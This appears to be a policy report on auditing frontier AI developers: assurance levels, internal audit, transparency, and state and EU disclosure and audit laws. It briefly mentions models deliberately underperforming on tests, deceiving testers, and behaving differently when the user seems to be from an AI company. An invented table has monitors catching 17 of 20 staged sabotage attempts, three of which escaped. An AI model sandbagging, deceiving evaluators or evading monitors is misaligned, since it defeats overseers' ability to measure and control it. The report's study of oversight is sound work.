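Some claims deserve more checking than others. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. For each level, they give an example of a conclusion an auditor might reach.

| Level and duration | Access | Methods | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: a few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through its ordinary interface, with safety filters on or off; its written reasoning; a little internal information | The auditor's own tests, limited attacks on the safeguards, a few interviews | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks |
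| AAL-2: at least several months | Samples of training and test logs, records of computing power, unredacted safety cases, past incidents, staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's tests, looking for deliberate underperformance by the model, comparing decisions with policy | The company's test results hold up, and it followed its release procedure for this model |
| AAL-3: several years | Every model, including its internal workings, and any process or decision the auditor wants to examine | Continuous monitoring, with a review of major decisions as the company makes them | The company has done no undisclosed training above an agreed size |
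| AAL-4: continuous | Full access for several independently chosen teams, including short-notice inspections of buildings and hardware | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, rewards for whistleblowers | The company obeyed limits on dangerous training, even allowing for attempts to cheat |

The main difference between the levels is how much the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1, auditors largely accept what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they have examined, but they assume their samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them. AAL-3 auditors should catch most concealment, though not a very sophisticated scheme that interferes with the monitoring itself. AAL-4 is meant for situations where the reader expects cheating, such as an agreement on AI between the United States and China.

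Higher levels also cover more of the company. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about the part it examined but readers draw the wrong conclusion about the whole. A developer may have a well-protected public chatbot and a much riskier internal tool. It may also change a filter's settings the week after the audit. They therefore want each audit opinion to list the conditions it depends on, and to lapse when one of them changes. Company accounts need such a rule less because they describe a year that is over.

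The biological-weapons filters that Anthropic left off for its contractors illustrate how the levels differ. An AAL-1 auditor of Claude would probably have tested the filters on the public product and found them working. An AAL-2 auditor might have found the gap by sampling contractors' conversations or talking to someone who managed them, but could also have missed it by sampling elsewhere. An AAL-3 audit would have covered contractors' tools from the start, and automatic monitoring could have raised an alarm during the 11 months when their conversations went unfiltered. AAL-4 would have added little, because nobody has suggested that Anthropic hid the gap deliberately.

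### Why start with AAL-1 and AAL-2?

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of leading AI systems, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year.

Those sums are small for the largest developers, so cost alone can't explain the recommendation. The larger obstacle is that nobody yet knows how to do the most demanding audits. An AAL-3 auditor must account for how the company uses its computing power to be confident that it isn't training an undisclosed model, and there are no methods yet for doing this at full scale. In January 2026, the group thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon.

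Auditors are scarce too. The group estimated that specialised safety evaluators employed only a few hundred people full-time. Chiodo also told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team. If a government demanded AAL-3 from every developer at once, audit firms would probably hire unqualified people and sell weak audits as AAL-3.

AAL-1, by contrast, was already possible in January. It can reveal dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents. The most advanced developers need AAL-2 because they will meet new dangers first, and because an auditor who relies on their statements can't discover when practice differs from policy. The group admits this recommendation is interim and does not say when AAL-3 should become the norm.

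AAL-1's weakness as a minimum is that readers may give it too much credit. The group concedes that some other fields wouldn't call such limited work an audit. "Audited at AAL-1" could sound like a safety certificate to someone who doesn't know that the auditor took most of the company's statements at face value. The label would be less likely to mislead if every mention of it came with a sentence explaining this.

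### Two real assessments on the scale

Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. This seems right on access and trust, because METR saw unpublished material and the checklist that Anthropic completed resembles the signed statements that financial auditors collect from managers. The review does not qualify as AAL-2 because, as Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) describe it in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, it relied primarily on Anthropic's answers and not on direct inspection of the sensitive evidence.

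However, the review belongs near the bottom of AAL-1 because METR spent most of its effort on Anthropic's arguments, and AAL-1 normally includes the auditor's own tests. METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's misalignment claims falls below the scale because the three reviewers worked only from the company's internal report.

OpenAI's summer 2026 pilot, in which METR and Redwood Research examined its monitoring of AI agents, is harder to classify. The evaluators had access to internal code and documents, which is typical of AAL-2. But the work lasted three weeks, covered one safeguard and involved only some technical staff, whereas an AAL-2 audit takes months and includes interviews about safety, security, policy and products. The pilot seems to justify about as much confidence in OpenAI as an AAL-1 audit would, since examining one safeguard closely provides little evidence about the others.

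A reader who cared only about the monitoring would have learned more from the pilot than from a typical AAL-1 audit. The scale doesn't show this well because each level reflects both how closely the auditor looked and how much of the company the audit covered. Brundage and colleagues reduce the problem by asking auditors to state the scope of their work as well as its level.

METR's study of the speed of research at Anthropic comes closer to AAL-2. It took 11 weeks and drew on interviews and much internal data. But it addressed only one question, and the check that Anthropic dropped concerned how computing power was divided. AAL-2 auditors would expect to see that division in the company's records.

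### Internal audit as a bridge

A company can audit itself before outside auditors arrive. Internal auditors, who are usually employees but can be contractors, test whether the company's rules and safeguards work. They report to the board so that the managers responsible can't suppress the results. Listed companies and banks commonly have such a team. Anthropic's Stress-Testing Team mainly looks for weaknesses in a risk report's arguments, whereas internal auditors would check whether the safeguards described in the report are switched on.

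Internal audit can serve both learning and accountability. Staff can discuss a fault without worrying about publicity, and managers can fix it quickly. The board gets an account from people who don't work for those managers. If the auditors keep good records, an outsider can later check their work without repeating all of it. For example, if they tested a filter on 200 routes into a company's models and got 10% of the results wrong, an outside auditor who reran 20 of those tests, chosen at random, would have about an 89% chance of finding at least one error.

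Gomez and colleagues set out how an AI developer could build such a team. They divide its work into three layers:

- **The model:** do tests of dangerous abilities measure what they should, and do filters block harmful answers? This is the most direct evidence about danger, but it needs scarce experts and goes out of date fastest.
- **The systems around the model:** do access controls, monitoring and plans for responding to incidents work in daily use? Ordinary security auditors can do much of this, and their findings last longer.
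- **Governance:** do the right people make decisions with the right information? These audits are the cheapest, but can be misleading on their own. The credit-reporting company Equifax had documented its risks and its procedures for handling incidents, but left known vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers exploited them in 2017.

The group favours a permanent head of internal audit who can hire outside specialists. The permanent staff would handle the most sensitive material, while the specialists would contribute skills the company lacks and make the work more credible. A company needn't start with a full team. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

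Auditors usually examine high-risk areas once a year. If a filter fails at a random time and stays off, an annual audit will find the failure after six months on average, and a quarterly one after six weeks, assuming the auditors look in the right place. But quarterly audits take staff away from other safety work. Gomez and colleagues would reserve quarterly audits for the highest risks and the aftermath of serious incidents, and add quick six-to-eight-week reviews when something unexpected happens. An automatic alarm is probably better than any of these for checking something as simple as whether a filter is on.

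### What internal audit can't do

The most obvious limit is that outsiders may see internal audit as a company "marking one's own homework", as Gomez and colleagues acknowledge. Brundage and colleagues say that internal audit alone isn't independent enough to give credible assurance. They cite Boeing, where some employees were supposed to represent the US aviation regulator when certifying aircraft. In internal surveys, 39% of these employees perceived undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Reporting to the board should reduce such pressure, but a board may also want good news, and the public usually can't see what the board was told.

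Few people understand both auditing and advanced AI. A developer could move engineers into the audit team, but they would have to wait a while before testing any safeguards they had built.

Employees may also get unrepresentative answers from the models. According to Krywko, researchers at the non-profit laboratory Transluce found in August 2026 that models behaved differently depending on who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but answers tended to be more cautious when the user seemed to work at an AI company. An internal auditor who tested a model from an obviously internal account might therefore find it slightly safer than customers would.

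The proposal is also untested. Gomez and colleagues draw on experience in other industries, and they rated each option low, medium or high by judgement rather than measurement. They found little evidence that assurance at AI developers covered company-wide governance or compliance with safety frameworks. A pilot in which outside auditors rechecked an internal team's findings would be a good way to test the proposal.

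### Is there anything to audit yet?

All these plans assume that auditors have claims to verify and methods for verifying them. Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that neither exists for the danger of humanity losing control of AI. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.

She considered the companies' claims about this danger too general and imprecise for anyone to confirm or refute clearly, and no company's public claims covered all the important questions. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. A good score on a test of its behaviour may only show that training taught it to do well on such tests. Even a careful estimate could go out of date within months if AI suddenly began to improve itself much faster.

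So she thought the field needed to produce much more evidence before it could verify much. Outside investigators should work like scientists, who form hypotheses and find ways to test them, and should publish as much of their evidence about the danger as possible. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but they could disagree with the investigators' judgement on difficult questions because they would have seen the evidence behind it.

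The most surprising of the three benefits Cotra saw is that public evidence helps competitors learn from one another. Social and legal barriers make it hard for companies to share details privately with rivals. She often talks to researchers who read other companies' system cards and risk reports for practical ideas about training or monitoring, but usually find too little detail to copy them. If she is right, a more detailed public report would support learning as well as accountability, though much of the learning would happen at other companies.

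Publication would also let outside scientists help write safety standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but stand to gain much less than company employees from faster progress. Publication would let people judge the evaluators too. A company could more easily hire a friendly evaluator if evaluators were required to publish only a verdict.

METR's report on the July attack on Hugging Face comes close to what Cotra wants. It explains METR's methods but omits the prompts and code, and Cotra thought a careful reader could interpret the events about as well as she could. Anthropic's redactions made this harder in METR's November study. Companies may be more willing to release evidence about an attack that is already public than about how they build their best models. Cotra accepts that protecting trade secrets will prevent full transparency, so her approach works least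 well where the evidence is commercially valuable.

### The case for starting anyway

Brundage and colleagues published their proposal eight months before Cotra's essay, but they already shared much of her diagnosis. They wrote that AI has no generally accepted audit criteria and that companies' claims are often too vague to verify. But they expect standards to develop through practice. Audits should have lasting goals, such as testing whether safeguards work, and methods that change with the technology. Early pilots show which access auditors need and which checks fail, and governments can later require what worked. Even if a company claims almost nothing, an auditor can compare its conduct with the best practice elsewhere.

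This argument is convincing for many ordinary safeguards. An auditor doesn't need a settled science of AI to check whether a filter is on, whether the company released the same model it tested, or whether it followed its own release procedure. Anthropic's missing filters show that such mistakes happen, and they can be dangerous.

The case for an audit is less convincing for claims about a model's hidden aims. An auditor could confirm that a company ran every test it promised without knowing whether any of them would detect a deceptive model. Practice might not improve the standard either. Bank auditors can learn from their failures because missing money eventually comes to light, but a model that deceives its testers might give no sign until it was too late to learn from. For these claims, Cotra's proposal to investigate first and issue formal opinions later seems better. Her argument covers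 only loss of control, so a developer could accept it and still have its filters audited now.

### Where the real disagreement lies

The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers, says in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessment can complement a company's internal safety work but doesn't replace it. It says outsiders can confirm the company's work, test its conclusions with different methods, and supply skills it lacks. It also recognises that documents describe how a safeguard is supposed to work and may not reveal how it performs under stress.

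Neither Cotra nor the auditing group would object to any of this. Both want companies to manage their own risks, and everyone involved agrees the methods are immature. The Forum also says its paper doesn't cover broader auditing, so the paper shouldn't be read as rejecting audits.

The Forum differs from Brundage and colleagues over who decides what outsiders examine. It describes developers bringing in assessors at the times and depths most likely to be useful, and giving them only the minimum information necessary. That protects secrets, but a company can't know in advance what information assessors will need to find a fault it hasn't noticed. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to widen their inquiry when they find something unexpected, and to get more access for higher levels of assurance.

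Cotra and the auditing group disagree mainly about whom the public should have to trust. The group argues that many important details are legitimately secret and need experts to interpret them, so the public should rely on qualified auditors and an official body that inspects their work. Cotra wants outsiders to rely on evaluators' honesty but not on their judgement.

Under the auditing group's proposal, an accredited auditor of METR's November study could read the redacted analysis of bottlenecks, say whether it supported the conclusion, and answer to an oversight body for that opinion. In Cotra's view, outsiders would still lack the information they need to disagree with the auditor. The Forum's principle of minimum access does not settle whether METR should have seen the underlying data at all.

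## What laws and government agreements require

In most of the cases so far, developers decided what outsiders could see. Three American states and the European Union have passed laws that limit that choice. These laws, some of which take effect in 2027, require the largest developers to publish some documents, send others to an authority and keep the full versions on file. From 2028, Illinois will also require them to hire an outside auditor every year.

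### Three state laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Its main duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law concerns catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model evading control, helping someone make a weapon such as a biological one, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

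California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten topics, including thresholds, outside assessment and the risks of using models inside the company. With each new model, the developer must also publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as this report. The law does not require particular tests, and a developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so.

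New York's RAISE Act will impose nearly the same duties from January 1, 2027. MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) reported that Governor Kathy Hochul had signed the amendments that gave the law its present form by late March 2026. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can add reporting requirements without a new law. The original bill would also have made large developers hire outside auditors, but legislators removed that duty, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

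Illinois then adopted the audit requirement that New York had dropped. Its House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to none, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists no House amendments to the Senate's text. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require annual audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audits start a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

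### What the Illinois auditor will check

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section on frameworks and transparency. That section also bans misleading statements about risk and limits redactions, so in principle the auditor should consider whether published claims misled readers and whether the redactions were necessary.

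The auditor gets the unredacted version of everything the developer published under the law, and any other material reasonably necessary for the work. The developer can require the auditor to read this material on the premises and can restrict note-taking. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The audit report has to describe the methods, the evidence, any material departures from the law and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor signs it.

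The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The state also gets the redacted copy. The auditor may therefore be the only outsider who reads the full evidence, and officials who doubt the auditor's judgement will have little more information than the public.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) fairly describes the law as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification, though most of what the auditor verifies is compliance with a framework that the developer wrote. The audits could therefore become rituals of the kind Michael Power described. The law also calls for audits to follow generally accepted standards and best practices, which AI auditing still lacks.

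California has begun setting standards for AI auditors. On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 gives a state agency until January 1, 2028, to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A designated organisation can take payment from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result, and the organisation must be operationally independent of the company. Developers don't have to hire one. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and transparency, CIO Dive reported. A June version of the bill, summarised by CalMatters, let the state investigate auditors, remove them from the registry and refer them to the Attorney General.

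The two laws could help with the Illinois audits, because a developer in Illinois could choose an auditor that California had vetted. But California may not have its criteria ready until the day the Illinois duty begins, so the first audits will probably go ahead without them.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on developers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, carries this risk. Since August 2, 2025, developers of such models have had to evaluate them, reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to fine these developers a year later.

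The Act describes these duties briefly. The details are in the Safety and Security chapter of a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show they comply with the Act. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

Signatories to the Code send the Commission's AI Office their full safety framework and a full report on each model. In the model report, signatories have to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. Stein-Perlman had complained that developers' public reports lacked this kind of statement. The Code still doesn't require signatories to make it public in full. They need only publish a summary, and only where doing so is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

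The Act itself doesn't require outside evaluators, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* points out. But signatories to the Code agree to use them, except in some cases, such as when they can't find anyone qualified.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties in 2028 | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |
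| Main duties apply to | Models above 10²⁶ operations, revenue above $500 million | Models above 10²⁶ operations, revenue above $500 million | Models above 10²⁶ operations, revenue above $500 million | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Public gets | Framework and transparency reports | Framework and transparency reports | Framework, transparency reports and redacted audit report | Summaries, where necessary |
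| Authority gets | Summaries of internal-use risks; incidents within 15 days | Summaries of internal-use risks; incidents within 72 hours | Summaries of internal-use risks; incidents within 72 hours; redacted audit report | Full framework and model reports; serious incidents |
| Developer keeps | Redacted material for 5 years | Redacted material for 5 years | Redacted material for 5 years; full audit report while a model is deployed, plus 5 years | Documentation for 10 years |
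| Outside check | None required | None required | Annual audit | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### False statements, redactions and records

All three states prohibit "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or about how a developer manages it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances.

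Both conditions matter in the case of the invented developer that claimed its filter worked on every product, when its product list omitted a tool used by contractors. The staff believed the claim, so they acted in good faith. Whether the claim was also reasonable might depend on how they had compiled the list. It probably was if they had asked every team, but a court might decide otherwise if they had copied an old list without checking it. The ban therefore gives developers a reason to check their claims as well as to believe them.

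The states also allow redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy permits. Readers then at least know that something is missing and which grounds the developer relied on. But a developer can still cite several grounds at once, as Anthropic did over METR's November study.

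Developers have to keep redacted information for five years. That should discourage them from removing a passage merely because it is embarrassing, since the Attorney General might obtain it in a lawsuit. But the duty covers what the developer removed from a document, not evidence that the drafters never included, such as the first answers to a staff survey. It also does not clearly cover test logs. An investigator three years later could read a deleted paragraph about a filter and still be unable to check its figures by counting the requests again.

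### Two channels for one report

Some regimes have developers write a fuller report for an authority and a shorter one for the public, because publishing some information would help attackers or competitors. Ideally, staff can then write candidly in the full report while the public relies on officials to act on it.

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have made public the risk assessments for models that a company uses internally, but amendments replaced publication with confidential summaries, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Large developers now send a summary to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. New York's law is slightly stricter because the state's office has to agree to any other schedule. Both states exempt these summaries from their public records laws.

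The American laws adopt only part of the two-channel design, because the authority also gets a summary rather than the full report. An official who reads that a company's monitoring is adequate can't tell from the summary how the company tested it. Under the European Code, officials get the full model report, so they can at least read the company's argument.

Confidentiality may not be enough to make authors candid either. American pilots sent in no reports of their mistakes when the reports went to the FAA, which could punish them. California's Attorney General can seek penalties for misleading statements, and SB 53 doesn't bar the state from using a company's summaries against it. Such a bar would encourage companies to be frank, but the state would lose a way to hold them to account.

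### An internal-use report, worked through

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) guide by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, proposes one report format to satisfy California, New York and the EU Code. A developer would write a report whenever it started using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and would argue in it that doing so was safe. The report could usually focus on the most capable or riskiest model.

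According to the guide, the danger arises only when three risk factors are present together, so a developer can make its case by showing that one is missing. The guide also covers insider threats and suggests sending most of the evidence about them only to regulators.

The table applies this approach to an invented developer whose new model writes code for its staff.

| Question | What the authority reads | What the public reads |
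|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | Scores and sample transcripts from tests of hacking skill | It finds software flaws better than any released model |
| What can it reach? | A list of the systems that its agents can change | It can change some of the company's own software |
| Would staff notice sabotage? | Monitors caught 17 of 20 staged attempts, and how the other three escaped | Monitors caught 17 of 20 staged attempts |
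| Could an employee misuse it? | Who can switch off the safeguards, and how the company watches them | The authority has the details |
| When would the company stop using it? | If monitors caught fewer than 15 of 20 attempts, or any agent reached the training system | The same conditions |

The public version is short, but a critic can see from it that three of the 20 attempts escaped, and could reasonably argue that a limit of 15 is too low. The official can also ask whether the three escapes had a common cause. Saying only that monitoring was "robust" would protect no additional secrets and would leave the critic nothing to dispute.

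The guide's timing is also better than the states' because a report triggered by the start of internal use doesn't have to wait for the next scheduled summary. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to Maheshwari and colleagues. If a company sends summaries every 13 weeks, and a model's six weeks of internal use begin at a random point in that cycle, the chance that a summary falls due during those weeks is 6/13, or about 46%. More than half the time, the public would learn of the model before the authority got a summary covering it.

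### When nobody can check the full version

The two-channel design fails if the authority files the report away without understanding it. The public would then have given up information for a check that didn't happen, and might even be worse off than with no confidential report, because people tend to assume that officials have read what the law requires developers to send them.

California seems the most exposed to this problem. Its Office of Emergency Services mainly deals with disasters such as fires and earthquakes. SB 53 requires the office to review reports of critical safety incidents, but does not explicitly require it to review the summaries of internal-use risks. The office's annual public report, due from 2027, covers only these incidents. In Illinois, the summaries also go to an emergency management agency. New York has created a specialised office and will charge developers for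 its costs, so its staffing needn't depend entirely on the state budget.

Checking a developer's claims takes a lot of work. METR's study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models took roughly 27 person-weeks. A government authority that did one such study a year at each of eight developers would need about five full-time experts. That is affordable, but it would have to compete with AI companies and outside evaluators to hire them.

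An authority with fewer experts could still compare each summary with the last one, ask why a figure had disappeared, and choose one claim a year for an outside specialist to investigate. But it would need the legal power to demand the underlying evidence, and SB 53 doesn't expressly give the Office of Emergency Services that power.

### Protection for staff who report problems

Employees may know that a safety report is wrong before any authority does. SB 53 prohibits developers from punishing a "covered employee" for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

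Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to each person who makes a report and share the reports with directors and officers at least quarterly, except those accused in them. Bad news could then reach the company's leaders even if a manager wants to suppress it, which would help the company learn as well as protect the public.

The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, although California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees. The amendments to SB 53 also removed contractors from the protection. In Anthropic's case, contractors were the people working without the biological-weapons filters, so some of them may have been well placed to notice the problem.

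SB 53's list of protected recipients also omits outside evaluators and journalists. An engineer who tells METR about a broken monitor therefore can't rely on this section and depends on whatever the company has promised. Illinois has similar protections and has extended its general whistleblower law to good-faith reports of violations. The amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so staff in New York have to rely on other laws.

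### Does legal risk make reports more guarded?

A developer that can be sued over its safety report has a reason to let lawyers edit it. ZwillGen, a law firm, warns clients that misleading statements may now lead to civil liability and advises legal teams to review disclosures, though it also cautions against redacting too much. In editing a report, lawyers might remove the clearest sentence about a weakness written by the people who know most about it.

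Precise claims carry the most legal risk. If a developer publishes that its filter stops 95% of dangerous requests, one set of logs could prove it wrong. A competitor that claims only "strong safeguards" faces much less legal risk. Developers can also face penalties for breaking their own frameworks, so the laws could encourage more of the vague promises that Stelling and colleagues found in those frameworks.

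Legislators have partly answered the objection with the good-faith exemption, which protects reasonable mistakes, and the confidential channel. The direct penalties are also small, since $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just large enough to be covered. SB 53 doesn't make developers liable for the harm their models do. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, advertised this with the words "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Only the Attorney General can seek the state penalties.

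Ordinary lawsuits are probably a larger worry. A victim of an attack, or a shareholder who had lost money, might quote a developer's risk report in court. American law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's crash reports out of damages suits, but the three state laws give developers' risk reports no comparable protection. Exemption from public records laws stops a journalist from requesting a confidential summary, but it doesn't stop a court from ordering the company to produce it.

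A safe harbour would go further by reducing the liability of companies that met certain conditions. An early version of SB 813 might have protected developers whose models were certified, according to a summary in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* (2025). Under the final version, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The final version seems better while auditing methods are immature, because it lets a court consider how good the audit was. A strong safe harbour would make a lenient auditor very valuable to a developer.

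Record-keeping addresses a different part of the objection by making it riskier to hide a known problem, because the unredacted text remains on file. It doesn't make authors franker. A duty to keep test logs and early drafts would make hiding problems riskier still, although staff might respond by writing less down.

There is little evidence yet on how developers behave. Anthropic disclosed its missing filters seven months after SB 53 took effect, but that is only one company's choice. Requiring specific facts, such as the number of requests in a test and the languages it covered, could reduce the danger of vague wording, because a developer couldn't protect itself by omitting them. New York's office could probably require these facts under its power to add reporting requirements.

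### Pledges and proposals in Washington

At the federal level, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord with President Trump on September 29, 2026. They pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The Accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would not be breaking the law.

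A developer can also pledge to work with an evaluator but give it little time to test. SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before release, but that it got four. According to a voluntary standard that SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. NPR reported that no such laws exist. The Illinois law comes closest, but its auditors check compliance, and it sets no minimum time for testing a model.

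The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would go further than the Accord by requiring leading developers to embed outside evaluators in their development work. OpenAI backed the bill in September, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), which cites Politico. The bill was still a proposal as of that report on September 15.

Federal policy could also weaken the state laws. Shortly before New York enacted the RAISE Act, Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* explains. The order suggests several grounds for challenging state laws, including that they interfere with interstate commerce or violate the First Amendment, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. The order doesn't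 repeal the state laws, but SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress replaced the state requirements with a weaker national rule, outsiders could lose the audits before Illinois received any.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also in talks in mid-September about an industry body that would test advanced models before release, according to a CNN report cited by Rubio-Licht. The idea came from a July essay by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers and enforces them under government supervision.

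A shared body could fix some of the problems with separate contracts by setting a minimum testing period, applying the same tests to every company and choosing the evaluators itself. FINRA has authority because most brokerage firms have to belong to it and it can fine or expel them, but an AI company could leave a voluntary body after a bad result. The companies would also presumably supply much of its money and expertise, so it would need rules to keep them from controlling it.

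Even compulsory testing needs consequences when a model fails. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change what companies do without other tools, such as a duty to fix any faults found. Under the Illinois law, for example, auditors can recommend improvements, but the developer doesn't have to adopt them or explain why it hasn't.
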